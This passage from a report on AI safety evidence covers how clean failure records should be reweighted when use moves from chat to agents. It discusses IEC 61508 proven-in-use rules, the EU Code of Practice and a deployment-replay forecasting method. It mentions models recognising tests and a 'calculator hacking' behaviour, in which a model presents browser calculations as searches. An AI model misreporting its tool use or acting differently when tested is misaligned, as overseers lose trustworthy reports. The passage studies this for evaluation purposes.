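In the invented record, the 50,000 agent sessions would become 400,000 in six months. If there were no serious failures, the agent bound would fall from 60 to 7.5 per million. After about eight and a half months, there would be more evidence about agents than the record now holds about chat. A single serious failure would slow the fall in the bound. With one failure in *n* interactions, the 95% bound is about 4.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so one failure among the first 50,000 sessions would put the agent bound at 95 per million.

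As use grows, a clean safety record also supports confidence for less time, since each month brings more chances to fail. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much further operation such a record can support for self-driving vehicles, starting from a prior confidence that the system has no faults that could cause a mishap. If that prior confidence is 90%, the chance of avoiding any mishap is at least 94%, even over a further period of operation five times as long as the record.

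For a fleet of constant size, one clean year therefore covers the next five years. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the same record covers only about a year and a half, because the growing fleet drives the same distance sooner. The model can be extended to a company whose use doubles every two months. That company accumulates five times its past exposure in about five months, so its clean record, however long, covers only about that period.

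The 90% starting point is generous for a language model. Bishop and colleagues consider such confidence plausible for simple vehicles in mines and factories, but not generally for complex control software that relies on machine learning. With prior confidence of 50%, they estimate that the covered stretch shrinks from five times the length of the record to a fifth of it.

New exposure outweighs old only if the failures have had time to appear and someone notices and records them. An agent that puts a wrong figure into a spreadsheet in May may cause no visible trouble until the quarterly accounts in August. With agent sessions doubling every two months, only 35% would be old enough to have revealed a serious failure if every such failure took three months to surface. The 50,000 clean sessions would then count as fewer than 18,000, and the agent bound would rise from 60 per million to about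 170. Faster growth leaves a larger share of the record too recent to show slow failures. Chat evidence from a year ago is old enough for most of its delayed failures to have appeared, though they would be recorded only if someone was still looking for them.

### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting changes how much each kind of use counts, but it can't correct for differences between past and future interactions of the same kind. Agent sessions have been getting longer, for example, which gives a model more chances to do damage in each one. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 sessions were long. The rule of three gives a bound of 6,000 per million for those. If long sessions grow to 6% of all interactions, Bishop and Povyakalo's method puts the overall bound at 360 per million. This is ten times the bound from treating all agent sessions alike, with the same clean record and 60% agentic share.

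An upper bound on the failure rate rises most when a kind of use that was rare in the old record becomes common. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, only 6 of 3,000 tests covered one kind of demand. When that kind's share of real use rose from 0.2% to about 10%, the 95% bound rose from 1 failure per 1,000 demands to 40 per 1,000. Bishop and Povyakalo propose testing rare kinds more heavily in advance. With 300 extra tests of that kind, the bound under the new mix was only about 2.2 per 1,000. A developer could likewise run long agent sessions in a test environment before customers rely on them, though these tests are useful evidence only to the extent that they resemble real work.

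A new model is harder to accommodate because the old record comes from a system that people no longer use. Bishop and colleagues assume that neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. For vehicles that receive frequent upgrades, they say, the calculation would hold only between one upgrade and the next. But if a developer can convincingly show that an update doesn't make the system less safe, it can count the old version's clean record as the new version's, and any resulting error will be on the pessimistic side. For a language model, the developer would have to show that the new version is at least as safe in every important kind of use, and a higher average benchmark score isn't enough to show that. Fast growth again reduces the problem. If use doubles every two months and a new model takes over all of it on one day, then two months later the new model will have had as much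 exposure as all its predecessors combined.

The rule of three also assumes that interactions are independent. If one company's script starts ten thousand agent sessions every night with the same instructions, those sessions are closer to one trial than to ten thousand. If the 50,000 sessions came from 500 such scripts, and each script either always worked or always failed, there would be only 500 independent trials, and the agent bound would be 6,000 per million. Most real records probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, but a count of sessions doesn't show where.

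Reweighting the evidence can't correct for harm that nobody noticed. If people notice only a quarter of serious agent failures, the 50,000 sessions provide only as much evidence as 12,500 sessions in which every such failure would be noticed, and the agent bound rises from 60 to 240 per million. At a 60% agentic share, the combined bound becomes about 145 per million. The one-quarter detection rate is invented for illustration, and the actual rate can't be estimated from a record with no observed failures. A company could estimate that rate by having reviewers examine a random sample of finished sessions in full, or by planting known faults and counting how many its monitoring catches.

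### Keeping, discounting or discarding old chat evidence

The case for keeping old evidence at full value comes from Bayesian statistics, which combines prior knowledge with new data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an analyst with a record of no failures should use all the available information, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". A cautious upper bound can backfire when it feeds into a later calculation, such as one for deciding whether to release a product. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson similarly object that the rule of three gives a worst case rather than a best estimate, and that combining several worst cases compounds the pessimism. In the first row of the table above, for example, the separate bounds come to 6 per million even though the mix hasn't changed.

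Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate after a clean record. For the invented record, this gives 0.4 per million for chat, 8 per million for agents, and about 5 per million overall at a 60% agentic share. The overall figure is lower than the worst-case 37 per million but still twelve times the 0.4 per million that the same formula gives for the pooled record, so using a best estimate instead of the worst case doesn't remove the effect of the changed mix. The formula also makes agents look nineteen times as dangerous as chat simply because the company has observed less agent use.

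Keeping the chat evidence makes more sense if chat and agent failures are related, as they may well be when the same model does both jobs. Suppose that a company is confident that agents fail at most *k* times as often per interaction as chats do. The worst plausible case then has to respect that limit. With *n_c* clean chats, *n_a* clean agent sessions and an agentic share of *s*, the bound becomes

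3 × (1 − *s* + *s* × *k*) / (*n_c* + *k* × *n_a*).

For the invented record at a 60% agentic share, the choice of *k* makes the following difference.

| Agents fail at most | 95% bound, per million |
|---|---|
| as often as chat | 3 |
| twice as often | 4.6 |
| 10 times as often | 13 |
| 100 times as often | 30 |
| no limit assumed | 36 |

Much of the disagreement about old chat evidence is therefore about *k*. Someone who thinks a model's character carries over from chat to agents will choose a low value and keep most of the old record's weight, while someone who thinks tools change its behavior unpredictably will set no limit. The paired tests of refusals don't settle the matter, because their results vary widely between models and mostly concern harmful requests.

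Bishop and Povyakalo's method is a form of discounting, the middle position. It keeps the part of the record that fits the new mix and gives no credit for the rest. For a company that can't defend any value of *k*, this is the safest way to use a clean record, and it shows where further evidence would help most. Its weakness is that it treats chat and agent use as unrelated. Two models with equally clean agent records would get the same 36 per million, even if one also had a clean record over a billion chats and the other over only 50,000.

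Some researchers have also supported discarding part of the older evidence. Bishop and Povyakalo report that Miller and colleagues suggested in 1992 that testers drop results that don't conform to the new pattern of use. Bishop and Povyakalo later formally justified using only a relevant subset. Neither proposal would discard all the evidence from chat. Chat will still make up 40% of the invented company's future interactions, and for those the 950,000 old conversations remain the best evidence available, provided that the model and its users are much the same.

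Discarding all the old evidence is easier to defend when the old model is gone and nobody can show that its successor is at least as safe, or when the old monitoring could never have caught the failures that matter now. Even then, a company should discard only the clean interactions and keep the failures. If an old chat model once talked a user into a dangerous decision, that episode shows that such a failure is possible, even after the usage mix changes. A company that deletes its whole record to avoid false reassurance would also lose its list of known failures, which it could use to write tests for the new agent.

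## How developers, regulators and safety standards treat a change in use

Engineers who certify industrial control systems count a component's past service as evidence only if its new conditions of use are close to the old ones. The rules for AI models are looser. Most are triggered by a new model, a new feature or an incident, and few would be triggered by a slow change from chat to delegated work under the same product name.

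### Measuring use along with failures

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, build testing around the operational profile, or pattern of use. Testers choose test cases in proportion to how often each kind of input occurs in use, and record how long the program runs between failures. If neither the software nor the profile changes, the expected number of failures is

μ(τ) = λτ,

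where τ is the running time and λ the failure rate. Two other models in the article describe software under repair, whose failure rate falls as engineers remove faults. They also assume a fixed profile. If users take up riskier tasks while the repairs go on, both effects end up in the same failure count and the models can't separate them.

*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) recommends allocating development resources according to use. A team that followed this advice when nearly all use was chat would have tested its agent features least.

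Musa and Ackerman suggest building usage meters into products to count commands or transactions. Customers would report the readings regularly and with each failure report. The meters were meant to measure exposure, but separate counts for each command would also show when the profile had changed. AI companies already log much of this data for billing.

### When past service counts as proof

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as a controller that shuts down an overheating plant. It grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that run continuously, SIL 1 allows about one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and SIL 4 about one in 100 million. A component not developed under the standard can still qualify if its service record shows that it is "proven in use".

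Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reprints a 2005 explanation of the conditions. The earlier conditions of use must be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones. If they differ in any way, the applicant must show by analysis and testing that undiscovered faults are unlikely enough for the required level. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls for "evidence that the application is clearly comparable" and a formal system that distinguishes dangerous failures from safe ones.

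An annex to the standard covers statistical claims about software. Its 2000 text, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), lets engineers combine experience from several sites only if the software version is identical, the operational profile is similar and failures are reported through an effective system. The annex then applies what amounts to the rule of three, so 30,000 demands without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

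A later part of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2016) limits software safety claims based on previous use to safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2, and requires a description of that use. An AI company held to that requirement would have to say which products and kinds of job produced its record, not only that it had a million interactions without a serious failure.

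### How similar is similar enough?

Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, invents a case to show what can go wrong when an assessor accepts a new use as "sufficiently similar" to the old one. The software in a temperature sensor has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. In the old plants, extreme heat is rare, and operators shut the plant down and restart the sensor after each episode. A new customer's plant reaches those temperatures for a few hours every day. The sensor also has new support chips, which raise more error signals in the heat. Without the restarts, the errors fill a small area of memory until the software crashes, about once every two weeks. This is nearly 300 times the rate that SIL 1 allows, even though the new conditions are within the sensor's specification.

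The restarts had hidden the fault, and something similar could happen with a language model. Each new chat usually starts with little or no earlier context, while an agent that works for hours carries its earlier mistakes forward. A clean record from many short conversations may therefore be partly due to how often people start new chats.

Ladkin (2015) argues in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that past and future inputs must have identical distributions. He describes software with a maintenance mode in which its critical function routinely fails. If a new customer's inputs match the old record except for one infrequent combination that switches this mode on, the software will fail in service.

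Taken literally, Ladkin's condition that future inputs have the same distribution as past ones would rule out nearly all deployment evidence about language models. He makes the same point about operating systems, where the full sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown has probably never occurred twice, so nobody can show that the future distribution will be identical. Long conversations and agent sessions are just as unlikely to repeat. But if the distributions only have to be similar, somebody has to decide which differences matter, and the assessor in Ladkin's hypothetical example decided wrongly.

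Broader testing can make the decision less critical. Bishop (2013) writes in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* that the failure rate can become fairly insensitive to the profile if engineers test for even coverage of the program's code. A language model has no comparable set of code branches to cover, so the nearest substitute is probably to test each important kind of job at length, even if it is rare now.

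The proven-in-use rules treat a change in use as a reason to re-examine old evidence, more clearly than any of the AI rules do. But engineers apply them mainly when someone proposes to put a component into a new system, and no one makes such a proposal when a chat app's users slowly begin to delegate work to it. The 61508 Association also expects users of components to review and update their reliability records regularly, but this would help detect a gradual change only if the records covered the kinds of use as well as the failures.

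### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code offers one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission begins enforcement. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of models with systemic risk. It treats evaluation as part of a model's whole lifecycle and commits companies to keep assessing whether their safeguards work.

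Under the Code, a company must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Examples include material changes in how the model is used or integrated into other systems, changes in its capabilities, and serious incidents. A large move from chat to agents could therefore require a company to update its report even if the model stayed the same.

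This is the most direct provision on changing use in the AI rules considered here, but it depends on the company noticing the change and judging it material. The Code does not say how large a percentage change must be to count as material, so a company whose share of delegated work grows by two percentage points a month could treat each month's change as too small to matter.

Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The Code waives this if the model's capabilities, propensities and *affordances* (such as the tools it can use) have not changed. A model could qualify for this exemption even if customers have started to use it differently. The company would still have to report a material change in use, but would have no fixed date by which to check for one.

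The Code also lets a company do less for a new model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model it has already assessed. The comparison mainly covers risk scenarios, benchmark scores and known differences between the models. A new model could pass even if people used it for overnight coding jobs and used the reference model for chat, unless the company counted that difference as a new risk scenario.

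### Triggers in developers' frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing one. A major new feature counts if it means an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Adding an agent mode to ChatGPT could count, but a fivefold rise in the use of an existing agent mode probably wouldn't, because OpenAI would not have changed how it deploys the model.

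Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which the company has since replaced, required a new full assessment after either a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure of training computation that accounts for better methods, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Both conditions concern what a model can do, so a change in how customers use it would not meet either one.

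Incidents can prompt a review of how well tests match actual use. In a post on the safety of long-running models, OpenAI says it paused internal deployment of a new model after several incidents, then built monitoring that follows whole runs and developed new tests from the failures it had observed. OpenAI writes that evaluations should reflect the distribution and length of real runs. Musa and Ackerman give essentially the same advice, though OpenAI's recommendation followed failures in use.

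OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, also use evidence from past deployment. One regular evaluation, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Tasks that were rare when the company collected the prompts will have contributed few of them, so the tests can lag behind a change in use.

### Replaying old conversations on a new model

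OpenAI has developed a method that makes more systematic use of past traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
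3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same measurements to real traffic and compare.

The replayed conversations are real, so a model is unlikely to identify them as a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as an evaluation, compared with close to 100% for conventional tests.

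Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the true rate of a behavior changed by at least half between models, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. On the kinds of misbehavior that Challenging Prompts also covers, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

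Replay had more trouble beating the very simple forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay did better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but no better on the overall score. Its advantage was in the behaviors whose rates had changed substantially, where it did better on 8 of 11. Those behaviors matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows in advance which they are. The researchers finalized their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the software after the model's release.

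The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so replay is of little help with the rarest failures.

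### What replay shows about changing use

To separate the sources of error, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer both its own users' messages and those sent to GPT-5.2. Differences between the two sets of messages contributed less to the error than flaws in the replay software. With perfect software, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Old chats were still useful, though less accurate than recent ones. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, on recent models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent OpenAI traffic. In a related post, OpenAI warns that people now use AI differently, and that current failures may not appear in older public chats or may appear at the wrong rates.

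These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to keep using old chats, but they come from pairing old prompts with new answers. A company that has only its old failure counts can't update them this way. The main study also excluded Codex, the API and ChatGPT Enterprise, so it compared chats only with other chats. Williams and colleagues say their results shouldn't be read as evidence that the method works when models' abilities change suddenly.

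An estimate based mostly on chat traffic can understate how often a model will misbehave after release. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 chat turns and 100 of every 100,000 agent turns. If agents made up 5% of turns in the old traffic and make up 30% after release, the overall rate rises from 14.5 to 37 per 100,000 turns.

| Traffic that the company replays | Forecast per 100,000 turns | Real rate after release |
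|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 10 | 37 |
| Old mix, 5% agents | 14.5 | 37 |
| Chat and agents separately, combined at 30% agents | 37 | 37 |

Even a flawless replay of the old mix would give an estimate that is too low by a factor of 2.6. If the company makes a separate forecast for each kind of use, it can apply the mixture formula to whatever mix it expects, which it can't do with a chat-only sample.

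For the typical misbehavior, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments complicate this comparison. Whatever the cause, rules that require a review only when a new model is released would miss much of this variation.

### Extending replay to agents

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and services that have changed since the original run. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools. It had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

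The simulation was tested on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees. Another model compared pairs of real and simulated runs and tried to identify the real one. It chose the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of the extra information, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own earlier traffic, its misbehavior rates were close to the real ones.

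Matching a model's own traffic is easier than forecasting how a new model will behave. A new model may do the job differently and make requests the old one never made, in which case the record of the original run is less useful. OpenAI's workforce is also far from typical, so even accurate rates for its Codex runs might not apply to a customer's invoice-processing agent.

Customers could partly fill that gap themselves. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a company save its agents' investigations and rerun them on a new model with the recorded tool outputs. The company could then compare the conclusions across, say, 50 saved cases. This makes no live calls and tests the company's own mix of work. But recorded outputs exist only for the tool calls the old model made, so the method can't test what happens when a new model tries something different, perhaps something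 dangerous.

### Detecting a gradual shift

Frequent model releases help keep replay up to date, since each one calls for a new sample of traffic. OpenAI's study covered four deployments in about eight months. But at the fastest growth rates, use can change a lot even in the two months between samples. If the odds of delegated use double every two months, a delegated share of 20% grows to 33% in two months and 41% in three.

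A company could use changes in its usage mix, rather than releases, to decide when to review its safety evidence. For example, it could hold a review whenever the share of any important kind of use has doubled since the last one. If the odds that a use is delegated doubled every two months, the delegated share would rise from 5% to 10%, and trigger a review, in a little over two months.

The company has to compare current use with the mix at the last review. Suppose it instead compares each month with the one before and acts only when a share has grown by more than half. At the same growth rate, delegation would rise from 5% to 6.9%, then to 9.5% and 13%. No monthly increase would exceed the threshold, so delegated work could come to dominate without triggering a review.

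The categories also have to separate short agent sessions from long unattended ones, or the long ones can multiply while agents' share of use stays the same.
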